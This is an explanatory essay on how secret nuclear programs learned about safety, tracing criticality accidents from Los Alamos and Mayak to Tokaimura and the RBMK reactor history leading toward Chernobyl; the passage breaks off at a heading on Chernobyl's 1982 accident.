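# How Secret and Classified Technology Programs Learned About Safety

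## What is a closed technology program, and how does it learn about danger?

A closed technology program keeps its work, its failures or both hidden from outsiders because of a law, an order or a company policy. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. The American and Soviet plants that made nuclear weapons after 1945 were also closed programs, as were many missile, submarine and space projects. All of them handled dangerous things, largely without the customers, newspapers and lawsuits through which a society ordinarily learns that a product is dangerous.

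Some closed programs had terrible accidents, and others ran for decades with very few. Open industries have disasters too, so an accident in a closed program doesn't prove that secrecy caused it. The question of how secrecy affects safety has recently come up about AI companies, because a few firms build the most capable AI systems and can use them in-house before releasing them to the public, or without ever releasing them. This is usually called internal deployment. If a fault appears at that stage, the company decides who hears about it.

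### Classification and compartmentation

Classification is the formal marking of information as secret, with rules about who may see it and penalties for telling anyone else. Normally an official judges that releasing a document would damage national security and stamps it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

The U.S. Congress made nuclear weapons information secret by default in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material (chiefly enriched uranium and plutonium) and using it for power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb program from the Army, had decided it could safely publish. The maximum penalty for passing on restricted data with intent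 to injure the United States was death.

Information that fits the definition is restricted data from the moment it exists, even if nobody has stamped it, the classification specialist Arvin Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*. Officials call it "born classified". The rule applies no matter who produced the information. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy ruled that privately generated work on separating isotopes with lasers was restricted data. For safety, the breadth of the definition probably matters more than the penalties. How a uranium solution behaves in a tank is data on producing fissionable material, so a warning about the tank is also secret from the start.

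Congress also made the AEC responsible for safety. The agency could set standards to protect health and prevent explosions, and its production contractors had to accept frequent inspections by AEC employees. The same agency therefore owned the plants, guarded their secrets and inspected their safety.

Compartmentation divides secret work further, so that each person learns only what the job requires. Quist found it in use in 1940 among the civilian scientists who organised American war research and wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. People often blame it on General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who later ran the Manhattan Project. Groves enforced it strictly to keep scientists focused on their work, as well as to protect secrets. He later testified that if he told the leading scientists about the whole project, they would go "frittering from one thing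 to another" and neglect their own jobs.

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, staff wore coloured badges that showed how much they were allowed to know. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein describes them in *Secrets*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. Guards with yellow badges could enter the technical areas but could not hear anything classified. Technicians with red badges could learn a good deal about their own jobs but nothing beyond them. Holders of white badges had wider access, and the director, Robert Oppenheimer, started a weekly colloquium for them.

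The physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentation had kept American scientists from realising, in the autumn of 1940, that they could produce enough light uranium (the isotope uranium-235) for bombs. British scientists, who could compare notes, worked this out and told Washington in the middle of 1941. Szilard was arguing against compartmentation, so his estimate of the delay deserves some caution. He also admitted that the scientists broke the rules on purpose, and that men from other sites would come to his office and tell him things he was not supposed to know. Information moved more freely inside programs like this than a reader of their manuals would expect, and this sometimes helped the programs.

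*Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, gives a smaller example. The Army had young technicians punching numbers into calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Feynman got permission to tell them, and in the next three months they finished nine problems and invented better methods. He attributed the improvement to telling them. But by his own account, he had also just replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising, so the change in supervision may also have contributed.

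### Enemies, the public and colleagues

A program can keep secrets from an enemy, its own public or its own staff, and each kind of secrecy affects safety differently.

In 1940 American physicists voluntarily withheld a measurement indicating that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the American result might have changed the German program significantly. The secrecy worked as intended, and the German error went uncorrected for the rest of the war. Any group of engineers can be left with such an error when outsiders don't publish the results that could correct it.

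A program can keep secrets from the public for reasons that have nothing to do with an enemy. By early 1947, doctors working for the bomb program had injected plutonium into seventeen patients. An AEC declassification officer refused to release a report on two of them. *The AEC's Reaction*, by a presidential panel of the 1990s called the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), says he feared a "devastating lawsuit" and the publicity it would bring. The directors of the biology and health divisions at Argonne, one of the AEC's own laboratories, thought that releasing the report would not harm the national interest. A fuller report from 1950 became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971. ACHRE also found that early Cold War guidelines instructed officials to protect the government's "prestige" as well as national security.

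The kind of secrecy most directly relevant to accidents is secrecy between colleagues. Feynman's example is the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium for the bomb. Army officers there knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so uranium in a water solution needs perhaps a hundredth as much to start a chain reaction and kill the people nearby. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist whom the Army had at first refused to let visit, saw workers wheeling around a large bottle of uranium solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes. Feynman then traveled to Oak Ridge to explain the danger. A lieutenant told him that the colonel wanted him to give the staff only the rules, not the physics.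 Feynman replied that people cannot follow rules they do not understand, and after thinking for five minutes, the colonel let him explain the physics.

Feynman's account is a very good story told decades later, which is a reason for care. In a footnote, Quist reports that J. M. Googin told him in 1988 that the plant's staff had known about the hazard and designed their equipment for it. According to Googin, the visitor only suggested a larger safety factor, and later measurements showed that the original equipment had been safe. The chemist Harold Urey's 1945 testimony was closer to Feynman's version. In every version, the warning, needed or not, came from a visitor whose knowledge the rules would have kept at Los Alamos.

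This sort of ignorance could extend to the most senior officials. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, a forum post drawing on published histories, says that President Truman and other senior officials outside the AEC did not know the size of the American nuclear stockpile.

### Six steps from hazard to remedy

Learning about safety takes several steps: people notice a hazard, report it, explain it, tell others who face the same danger, fix the fault, and check that the fix works. A failure at any step can be fatal. For example, one crew may correctly repair a fault in its own machine, and a second crew may die from the same fault because nobody told them about it.

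Public use helps reveal faults because many people use a product, in weather, moods and combinations that its designers never tried. A closed program has a few trained users who follow a procedure, and their skill can hide a fault that a less skilled customer would quickly find.

Someone then has to report the harm. An injured customer can complain to the maker or to anybody else, but an injured worker in a secret plant can complain only to the organisation that may have hurt him, and it may not want to hear. ACHRE found that in September 1947 the AEC's acting medical adviser proposed classifying medical papers on criticality accidents (unintended nuclear chain reactions in uranium or plutonium) and injury claims that involved secret processes. The AEC's insurance officials were also reading medical research before its release. They remarked that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness"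 among former employees, but they did not oppose its publication.

Explaining a failure is easier when several parties want the answer. Courts can make a manufacturer hand over its documents, and rival engineers take the product apart in the hope of selling a safer one. Inside a closed program, the explanation has to come from the people who hold the relevant information, and compartmentation may have divided it among them. According to Feynman, this was the problem at Oak Ridge, where the officers knew how much uranium a bomb needed but did not know how water would affect that amount.

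Journalists pass warnings on quickly, though not always accurately. In a closed program, people need permission to share a warning. The recipient must have a clearance and a need to know, so someone must first decide that the recipient's job requires knowing about an accident at another plant.

A closed program can fix a known danger faster than an open one. Lost sales, damages and regulators put pressure on reluctant manufacturers, but that pressure works slowly, while a colonel who wants a plant redesigned can order it. If he does not want the redesign, or has a production target to meet, nobody outside the program is in a position to insist.

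Customers keep testing a repair for as long as they use a product, but in a secret plant someone has to set out to check it. Feynman returned to Oak Ridge after a few months to review the blueprints for a new plant, which the engineers had designed so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up of uranium. He could not read the drawings. To find out whether a certain symbol was a valve or a window, he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the lines and discovered that he had found a fault. The discovery had required a person from outside the design team.

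All these aids can fail. Companies ignore complaints, courts take years and newspapers lose interest. Proponents of normal accident theory and high-reliability theory also disagree about whether any amount of learning can keep the most complex systems free of serious accidents.

### What a clean record proves

The number of times a system has run affects how likely people are to notice a danger, and we can calculate this effect. If a system has run n times without a failure, how high could its true failure rate still be?

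If each use fails with probability p, the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would produce n clean uses in a row less than 5% of the time, so statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

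After 300 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or one in a hundred. After 3 million, it is one in a million. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 300 uses, but it should appear about 300 times in 3 million, and many people will have noticed it. A secret weapon with 300 perfect firings may be as safe as a consumer product with 3 million perfect uses, but its owners cannot know that from the number of firings.

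O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook summary, states that the formula requires independent events and a constant probability. Closed programs often meet these conditions poorly. Future use has to resemble past use, so three hundred firings by a weapon's own engineers on a summer test range are weak evidence of how often it will fail in its first winter with conscripts. Repeated trials by one crew on one machine also count for less than the same number of independent trials. The count of zero failures must also be accurate. If operators don't report their failures, the formula will understate the risk.

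A program with few uses can partly get around this by measuring the margin of safety directly instead of waiting for something to fail. For example, an experiment can show how much uranium a tank can hold before a chain reaction begins, without anyone having to run the tank 3 million times.

### How outsiders know any of this

Historians depend on official declassification, leaks, and people who left and talked. Those people were defectors in the Soviet case and more often memoirists in the American one. All three sources are erratic. Quist observes that the explosion over Hiroshima was the first declassification of atomic information.

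Later releases have depended heavily on who was in office. Hazel O'Leary, the US Energy Secretary from 1993 to 1997, published a complete list of American nuclear tests and the size of the stocks of weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls her initiative the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the government's first public account of the bomb in 1945, but says its lasting effect was limited because her successors were more like her predecessors. A leak can have a larger and faster effect. In April 1991, the *New York Times* revealed a secret nuclear rocket program, Timberwind, on its front page, and the government soon declassified the program and then ended it. Wellerstein says his history must have gaps because he has never held a security clearance, but not having one also leaves him free to publish whatever he finds.

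These gaps include both failures and successes. Some failures are still missing because officials who feared lawsuits held back evidence of harm. Quiet successes are missing because releases tend to follow demand. FAS recalls that in the O'Leary years, environmentalists wanted environmental data, arms controllers wanted stockpile figures, and there was plenty of material that no one wanted. That material probably includes the paperwork for a valve that an engineer replaced in time. At Oak Ridge, for example, Feynman's alarming version reached a huge audience in a popular memoir, while Googin's reassuring one survives as a private communication in a footnote. Readers may be inclined to believe the alarming version anyway. Advisers to the Energy Department warned in SEAB's *Responsible Openness* that decades of secrecy had made people suspicious of everything the department did.

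The known accidents and successes of closed programs are minimum counts. Nobody knows which count is further below the true total, so general comparisons of accident rates between secret and open industries are unreliable. Well-documented single cases are more useful because readers can trace a hazard from the first person who noticed it.

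## How did nuclear weapons plants learn to prevent accidental chain reactions?

When a nucleus of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and each of these may split another nucleus. Many don't, because they escape through the surface of the material or something else absorbs them first. When an average of one neutron from each split causes another split, the reaction keeps itself going and the material is critical. If the average rises much above one, the reaction can grow too fast for anyone to stop it by hand.

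The average depends on the amount of material, its shape and what surrounds it. In a larger lump, neutrons have further to travel before they escape. A ball loses fewer neutrons than a thin pipe holding the same amount, because it has less surface area. Beryllium, water and the human body all bounce some escaping neutrons back. Water mixed into the material also slows the neutrons, which was the danger Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain.

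In June 1958, a solution of enriched uranium that was safe in narrow pipes went critical in a wider drum at Oak Ridge. Workers stored the solution in pipes about 13 centimetres wide, too narrow for it to go critical. During a clean-out, some of it leaked unnoticed through a valve into one of the pipes. Two operators then drained the pipes into an ordinary 55-gallon drum, expecting only water from a leak test. The uranium solution ran out first, and about 56 litres of it went critical. Eight people received radiation doses, according to McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues (2000) in *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, the standard history by American and Russian specialists.

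These accidents are not nuclear explosions. Heat and gas bubbles usually push the material apart within moments, and the reaction either stops or pulses. McLaughlin and colleagues describe 60 of them, 22 in processing plants and 38 in experiments and research reactors. The 22 plant accidents damaged no equipment, and only one left measurable contamination outside the site. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a paper by criticality specialists on the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, reports that the people killed in the plant accidents were standing within about a metre of the reacting material. Apart from the injured people, such accidents leave little evidence for a government to conceal.

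### Radiation protection becomes a profession

The Manhattan Project had to protect thousands of workers from radiation, whereas hospitals had protected only a few. In 1942 its Chicago laboratory, which was building the first reactor, set up a health division under the radiologist Robert Stone. Physicists in the division became known as health physicists, a name the profession still uses. They limited exposure to a tenth of a roentgen (a unit of X-ray and gamma exposure) per day, as American X-ray and radium specialists had recommended in 1934. To check whether workers stayed under the limit, they measured radiation in rooms and gave people film badges and pocket meters to carry.

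This system helps protect a worker who absorbs a little radiation every day, because someone can read his badge and move him to another job. It offers much less protection against a criticality accident, which can deliver a fatal dose in a fraction of a second. After such an accident, the badge only helps doctors estimate the wearer's dose. At Los Alamos, the physicists doing the experiments were responsible for preventing these accidents.

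### Two deaths with one piece of plutonium

Bomb designers needed to know how close to critical a given piece of metal was. The quickest way to find out was to stack material around it by hand while watching a neutron counter.

Los Alamos had at least two warnings before an accidental chain reaction killed anyone. The physicist Robert Wilson was helping a colleague stack cubes of uranium hydride on a wooden table when he noticed that their only neutron counter had lost power. When they switched it back on, it lit up immediately, and he thought adding a few more cubes could have been lethal. Wilson complained furiously to Oppenheimer but dropped the matter because he had to leave the next day for the first bomb test. *May 21, 1946* (APS News, 2014) reports that the incident stayed on his conscience. The second warning was an accident on 6 June 1945, when water seeped into a box of uranium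 cubes and the assembly went critical. It had no emergency shut-off, and the valves for filling and draining the water tank were 15 feet apart. Three people received significant doses of radiation, and the laboratory was using the same uranium again three days later.

On 21 August 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian was working at night, alone except for an Army guard elsewhere in the building. He was surrounding a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium with tungsten carbide bricks, which reflect neutrons. His counters showed that the last brick would take the assembly past critical. As he drew his hand back, he dropped the brick onto the middle of the pile. He pushed it off and took the pile apart, but he had already received about 510 rem, and he died within a month. (The rem and the rad are units of radiation dose, close enough here to compare directly. Without intensive treatment, about 400 at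 once kills roughly half the people who receive it.)

The laboratory promptly studied the accident, running the assembly again on 2 October to establish the dose. By then staff had noticed, reported and explained the hazard, and the people doing similar work knew what had happened, but they carried on working by hand.

On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same plutonium. He was lowering a beryllium shell over it while holding one edge up with the blade of a screwdriver, which he preferred to the spacers meant to keep the halves apart. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin knocked the shell away, but he received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The other seven people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem. APS News reports that none of the eight was wearing a radiation badge.

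Daghlian's death may have failed to stop this partly because his accident looked like a personal slip. He had been alone, at night, with a heavy brick in his hand, and an experienced man working in daylight with company could believe that he would do better. The warnings were also not enforced. Enrico Fermi, who had led the building of the first reactor, told Slotin he would be dead within a year if he went on like this, but Slotin was free to ignore the advice. Wilson had complained directly to the director, and nobody followed it up. Secrecy cannot be the reason, because Slotin had watched Daghlian die. Wartime hurry explains a good deal of what happened in 1945 but much less of what happened in May 1946, nine months after Japan surrendered.

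After Slotin's death, the second, Los Alamos made its experimenters operate such assemblies by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice* dates the stricter procedures to his death rather than Daghlian's. Even so, in December 1949 an operator testing a small reactor pulled out both control rods by hand with nearly all his instruments switched off. He received only a small radiation dose.

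The experimenters also kept making mistakes. In April 1952, an assembly went critical after two people independently made the same calculation error and nobody drew the graph that would have exposed it. In February 1957, another accident at Los Alamos produced about 40 times as many fissions as Slotin's and wrecked the machine. Nobody received a significant dose in either accident because nobody was nearby. Distance protected people from errors that nobody had foreseen, which care alone could not have done.

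The medical findings came out fairly soon. In 1952 Louis Hempelmann, who had run the health group at Los Alamos, and two colleagues published a long study of nine people irradiated in the two accidents. Five years earlier, the AEC's acting medical adviser had proposed classifying papers of this kind.

Soviet specialists were still assembling experiments by hand decades later. At Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons laboratory in the Urals, two of them stayed late on a Friday in April 1968 to do one more experiment. They left part of the machine in the wrong position and did not turn the warning instrument back on. One guided a heavy uranium shell into place with his hands while the other lowered it with a hoist, and both died. The investigators blamed overconfidence and haste; both men had theatre tickets for that evening. At Sarov, another weapons laboratory, an expert working alone in June 1997 copied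 the width of a copper shell from an old logbook as 265 millimetres instead of 205. He died within three days, and his assembly went on reacting for almost a week.

Like Slotin, the men at Chelyabinsk-70 had the knowledge they needed that evening to prevent the accident. Descriptions of the Los Alamos deaths were in print by then, and the men's own rule required them to treat any unmeasured assembly as critical. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Stratton, 1967) lists 34 accidents and eight deaths, and earlier versions had appeared in 1960 and 1961.

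### Mayak, 15 March 1953

The operators of processing plants, by contrast, were usually not physicists. Mayak was the plutonium works in the Urals that also contaminated much of the surrounding area. Its staff stored plutonium solution in steel vessels 40 centimetres wide. One rule limited each vessel to 500 grams of plutonium, and another required three of the seven vessels in the main row to stay empty at all times, so that fewer neutrons would pass between neighbouring vessels.

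By the spring of 1953 the staff were ignoring both rules. On Sunday 15 March, two of the vessels that should have been empty contained solution. The shift needed room for a delivery, so two operators set out to transfer the contents of those two vessels, numbers 2 and 4, into vessel 18 in the corridor. The log gave the following amounts:

| | Plutonium expected | Plutonium present |
|---|---|---|
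| From vessel 2 | 58 g | 58 g |
| From vessel 4 | 566 g | 566 g |
| Already in vessel 18 | 0 g | 224 g |
| Total in vessel 18 | 624 g | 848 g |

The missing 224 grams were in 5 litres of solution that somebody had moved from vessel 1 to vessel 18 without recording it. Investigators never found out who had moved it or when. They established that about 825 grams in 30 litres would go critical. Vessel 18 now held 848 grams (±45 grams) in 31 litres.

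The planned 624 grams already broke the 500-gram limit, but would probably not have gone critical. This is presumably why breaking the limit had come to seem harmless. The limit left room for mistakes, and the staff were using up that room for convenience. If they had planned to put no more than 500 grams into vessel 18, the same unrecorded transfer would have brought the total to 724 grams at most, still short of 825. (The concentration matters too, so this is only a rough comparison.)

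The operator beside vessel 18 disconnected the hose and saw the solution foaming violently. The vessel felt hot. He reconnected the hose, and the two men sent the solution back to vessel 4, added water and acid to cool it, and divided it among other vessels. Neither had any training in criticality, the building had no alarm, and they didn't realise what had happened. They decided not to report it and finished the shift. Before they left, they accepted another 614 grams of plutonium into a single vessel.

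No investigation began until two days later, when the man who had stood by vessel 18 fell ill and asked for a doctor. He had received about 1,000 rad. He lost both legs and lived for another 35 years.

At this plant, compartmentation and poor training had much the same effect on the people who most needed to notice a hazard, and it is hard to tell the two apart from outside. Poor training can last longer at a closed plant than at an open one because the operators have no other way to learn what blue flashes and hot vessels mean.

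Mayak was slow to correct this. In April 1957, uranium built up in a vessel there after managers had replaced mechanical cleaning with a quick acid rinse. The plant still had no alarm, and its operators still had no criticality training. The accident killed one operator. The plant then set up an experiment to measure how much solution its vessels could safely hold, because nobody in Russia had directly applicable measurements. Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford had been making such measurements for years, and American specialists were beginning to compile the results for plant operators around this time.

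The experiment lasted two months. On 2 January 1958, the team grew tired of draining a tank through a thin line into six-litre bottles, so three of them unbolted the tank and lifted it to pour out the rest. The solution changed shape as the tank moved, and their bodies reflected neutrons back into it, which started a chain reaction. All three died within a week, and a fourth person nearby later lost her sight. The managers then closed the measurement program.

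By December 1960, Mayak had alarms in at least one of its plutonium buildings. When one began sounding, the operator left the room to tell his supervisor, which may have saved his life. The whole alarm system went off shortly afterward.

American weapons plants had alarms and evacuation drills sooner, but they could be slow to fix known faults. At Los Alamos, a safety committee reviewed the plutonium recovery area about a month before an accident there in December 1958. The laboratory already planned to replace the large tanks with narrow pipes, and thought that procedures would be good enough for the six to eight months this would take. Then an operator switched on a stirrer in one of the tanks. The stirring thickened a layer of plutonium-rich solvent by about a centimetre at most, which was enough to start a chain reaction, and the operator died 36 hours later. The laboratory then installed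 the new pipes in about six weeks.

### The accident count

McLaughlin and colleagues list 13 Russian, 7 American, one British and one Japanese accident in processing plants, with nine deaths in all. Sorting their list by date gives this picture:

| Period | Soviet Union / Russia | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1956 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1957–1968 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
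| 1969–1999 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Around 1960, each of the two main countries had about one accident a year. The rate later fell to about one in ten years, by one estimate. Production had apparently grown quickly in the 1950s without a matching effort on safety, and managers then apparently hired criticality specialists, paid for measurements and replaced dangerous vessels. Every accident had more than one cause, and none came from equipment failure alone. All but one involved liquids or slurries, which leak, flow and collect in unexpected places.

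Before 1953, Soviet plants used vessels of unsafe shape almost everywhere to maximise production. By 1968 they had replaced more than 95% of them, while their accidents were still secret. Foreign specialists heard an analysis of the Russian cases at a conference in Versailles in September 1999, and the full accounts followed in the 2000 edition of the review.

The Soviet program learned to prevent accidental chain reactions at about the same time as the American one, so secrecy did not stop learning altogether. It chose a good remedy, because a narrow vessel prevents a chain reaction even when the operator is tired, untrained or lying about the contents. The ministry in charge could order the new vessels itself.

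The figures are small, though, and we cannot use them to judge which country was safer. If an accident had been equally likely in either country, twenty accidents would still have split at least as unevenly as 13 to 7 about one time in four. The counts also don't account for how much uranium and plutonium each country processed. A plant that handles twice as much solution has more chances to spill it into the wrong tank.

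The drop in accidents after 1968 is too large to be luck. At the earlier rate, the two countries would have had about 41 accidents between 1969 and 1999, but they had three. Lower production may explain some of the American improvement, since the United States began cutting its output of bomb material in 1964. It is a weaker explanation for the Soviet Union, which kept making bomb material into the 1980s.

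Another weakness of the comparison is that the secrecy ran mainly in one direction. From 1960, Soviet engineers could read American accounts in the open literature, while American engineers could read nothing about Mayak. Some of what the Soviet program seems to have learned by itself may have come from the more open American program. The accident record doesn't show how much this mattered.

In one case, Soviet secrecy may have allowed an accident abroad. In December 1963, a plant at Tomsk in Siberia had a long criticality accident in a tank meant to collect watery waste. Lighter organic solvent had been floating on top, where the level gauges could not detect it, and drawing uranium out of the water below. In August 1970, much the same thing happened at Windscale in England. About 39 litres of trapped solvent had been taking plutonium from each batch that passed through a vessel, perhaps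 for as long as two years. British engineers could have read about the solvent in the Los Alamos tank of 1958, so the general danger was no secret. But the Tomsk accident, which they could not have read about, was much closer to their own and might have led someone to look for trapped solvent.

Mayak had a solvent accident too, in December 1968, after its large-scale replacement of vessels. Solvent had got into a tank meant for water-based waste, and sampling suggested that the tank held more plutonium than the rules allowed. The shift supervisor had two operators draw off the solvent and pour it into a 60-litre vessel of unsafe shape, where it went critical. Everyone evacuated, but the supervisor tricked the radiation officer into leaving him alone, went back in and apparently tried to empty the vessel himself. The chain reaction started again and killed him.

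McLaughlin and colleagues write that at least one death resulted from a supervisor's anxiety to get a process back within limits before management found out. They don't name the case there, but the description closely fits this man. They recommend that employers encourage people to report such problems and "err on the side of learning more, not punishing more". The secrecy that mattered most that night was a supervisor's attempt to hide a problem from his bosses, which happens in every industry.

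### Two commercial plants

Private companies ran the plants at Wood River Junction in the United States and Tokaimura in Japan. Both had licences, regulators and access to published accounts of earlier accidents. Three of the nine deaths from accidental chain reactions in processing plants happened at these two plants.

The Wood River Junction plant in Rhode Island opened in March 1964 to recover enriched uranium from scrap left over from making reactor fuel. Workers washed traces of uranium out of a cleaning solvent by shaking it in narrow bottles, which was safe but tedious. In July a supervisor let an operator use a wide mixing tank instead, provided the solvent contained very little uranium. The company's licence did not cover washing the solvent at all. One other operator learned of the new arrangement.

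Then a piece of equipment clogged. Staff cleaned a highly concentrated uranium solution out of it and put the solution into bottles that were correctly labelled but identical to those for the solvent. On 24 July, an operator took one of these bottles by mistake and poured it into the tank, setting off a chain reaction. He received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later. When the plant superintendent went in and switched off the stirrer, the liquid settled into a more dangerous shape and went critical again. He and the shift supervisor learned this only from their unexpectedly high doses. The plant had been running for 131 days, and no regulator had visited it.

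JCO made reactor fuel at Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo. In September 1999, three of its workers were preparing a uranium solution for an experimental reactor. The licensed procedure limited them to 2.4 kilograms of uranium at a time and used tall, narrow columns for mixing. The company's own procedure had already replaced the first vessel with steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The workers also skipped the columns, which were awkward to empty because the tap was only about ten centimetres from the floor, and poured the solution into a wide tank with a stirrer.

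The workers put in four batches on 29 September and two more the next morning. The tank went critical near the end of the seventh batch, when it contained almost seven times the permitted amount. Two of the men died, one after 82 days and the other after 210. The reaction continued for about 20 hours while officials worked out how to drain the cooling water around the tank, and around 200 residents had to leave their homes. According to the licence, a criticality accident was not a credible event. JCO had no criticality alarm, and other organisations had to bring neutron detectors.

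McLaughlin and colleagues were about to print their new edition when the accident happened, and they delayed it to add the case. Accounts of how an otherwise safe amount of uranium becomes lethal in a wide tank had been public for almost 40 years. The company and the government officials who approved its licence had decided that those accounts did not apply.

This limits how far secrecy explains the accidents at Mayak. Workers at Tokaimura took much the same shortcut as those at Mayak in 1953 and 1958, moving a solution into the wrong vessel because the right one was inconvenient to use. Openness made a difference mainly after the accident. Specialists knew the details of Tokaimura within months, whereas the equivalent Russian details took more than 40 years to reach them. The Japanese government also moved to cancel JCO's licence.

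### Old lessons in newer plants

Tanks built to a safe shape still need checking, because they can deform. A fuel plant in Novosibirsk stored uranium waste in flat tanks designed to be 100 millimetres thick. Over the years the walls bulged, making the tanks as thick as 132 millimetres in places, and a uranium crust built up inside. In May 1997 the tanks went critical six times in just over a day. Nobody received a significant dose. The plant had been using more highly enriched uranium than the tanks' original approval allowed, and had not told the regulator for 13 years.

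The Los Alamos plutonium facility lost control of its safety program for a time, though no accident resulted. In 2011 technicians broke the criticality rules by placing eight rods of plutonium close together to photograph them. In June 2013 the laboratory's director halted most work in the building because of weaknesses in criticality safety, and some of it did not resume for more than three years. The laboratory, which had written the standard history of criticality accidents, had to rebuild its own safeguards against them. The building has since gone back to making plutonium cores for warheads, so the need for those safeguards is growing again.

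When the NCSD Education Committee reviewed the subject in October 2020, the last reported accident anywhere was at Tokaimura, 21 years earlier, and the last in the United States was in 1978. Its members credit better standards, equipment and oversight, and the sharing of lessons between sites. That is plausible, but the clean record alone cannot show that the industry has become safer since 2000. By the rule of three, 21 years without an accident puts the 95% upper bound on the accident rate at 3/21 a year, or about one every seven years, which is higher than the estimated rate before 2000 of one every ten years.

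## Why did earlier Soviet reactor accidents not prevent Chernobyl?

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran Mayak and was in charge of the Soviet nuclear weapons program, also designed the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Officials had given the ministry a dull name to discourage curiosity. The reactor was an RBMK, a stack of graphite blocks 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across, with about 1,700 vertical tubes running through it. Most of the tubes held uranium fuel, and water flowed up past the fuel and boiled to make steam for the turbines.

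In September 1966 the Soviet government approved a series of RBMK power stations, the first near Leningrad. The weapons ministry would design the reactors and supply the fuel, and the Ministry of Power, which ran the civilian electricity supply, would operate the stations. This history comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, by a group of advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, who had worked at Chernobyl and may have been readier than most to blame the designers.

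The Leningrad plant was an exception. The 1966 decree had assigned it to the Ministry of Power, but by 1975 the weapons ministry was running it, according to *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024), a history based largely on memoirs. The plant's first director had brought much of his professional staff from weapons sites in the Urals and Siberia.

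Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Power. Its planners had compared three reactor types and found the RBMK the worst on engineering and economic grounds. In 1968 the two ministries chose a gas-cooled design, but the following year they switched to the RBMK because the equipment was easier to get.

### Leningrad, 1975

In an RBMK, the graphite slows the neutrons and the water absorbs some of them. Steam absorbs fewer, so when more of the water boils, the power can rise and boil still more water. Control rods, which contain a strong neutron absorber, must counter this effect. The designers had calculated that the chain reaction would die out if the core lost all its water. Calculations from 1980 onwards predicted a runaway instead. Measurements at the Leningrad plant had already shown that the steam effect grew as the fuel aged and the staff removed the extra absorbers that came with the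 first fuel load.

Early on 30 November 1975, the night shift at Leningrad's first reactor was taking one of its two turbines out of service for repair. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, a waste product that absorbs neutrons, began to build up in the fuel. The shift could wait a day or two for the xenon to decay, or restart at once by pulling out control rods to compensate for it. The deputy shift chief ordered a restart. A two-hour stoppage could reduce output by more than a million kilowatt-hours, and the staff stood to lose their bonuses.

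The operator, Mikhail Karrask, pulled out almost all the rods he controlled by hand, leaving fewer than the eight the rules required. He also adjusted the detectors so that the protection system would let him raise the power. Only a small region of the core restarted, and the fuel in it overheated. A tube burst, a moisture alarm went off, and Karrask shut the reactor down. The staff had to remove nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, and nobody warned the nearby town. Much of this account comes from an engineer named Abakumov, who was on the same shift and blamed Karrask. He thought other operators would have lacked the skill to restart the reactor in that state, and so could not have caused the accident.

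The weapons ministry investigated its own accident, and the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the tube. But in May 1976 a commission of the same ministry recorded that the steam problem was unresolved and that safety depended on shutting the reactor down quickly. The Kurchatov Institute, the Moscow laboratory responsible for the science behind the RBMK, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. Nobody had built one by April 1986, when the control rods still took 18 seconds to go in fully.

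The ministry did make smaller changes. It ordered richer fuel and automatic controls for separate regions of the core, and newer reactors got more control rods. According to Yusov and colleagues, it also set a minimum of 15 rods in the core. (The rule counted partly inserted rods as fractions, so the figure is really 15 rods' worth.)

The Ministry of Power was about to start up its own RBMKs, but its staff could not join the inquiry or read its papers. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the Leningrad control room the day after the accident but could not see the shift log, because the director had forbidden his staff to share such information with the Ministry of Power. On 1 December the government approved the design of Chernobyl's second pair of reactors, including the one that later exploded.

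The 15-rod rule reached Chernobyl, but nobody told the operators that with too few rods in the core, the emergency shutdown might not work. The operating instructions treated the number as a way of keeping the power even across the core. Feynman had objected at Oak Ridge to instructions like this, which left out the safety reason for a rule.

### Chernobyl's own accident in 1982

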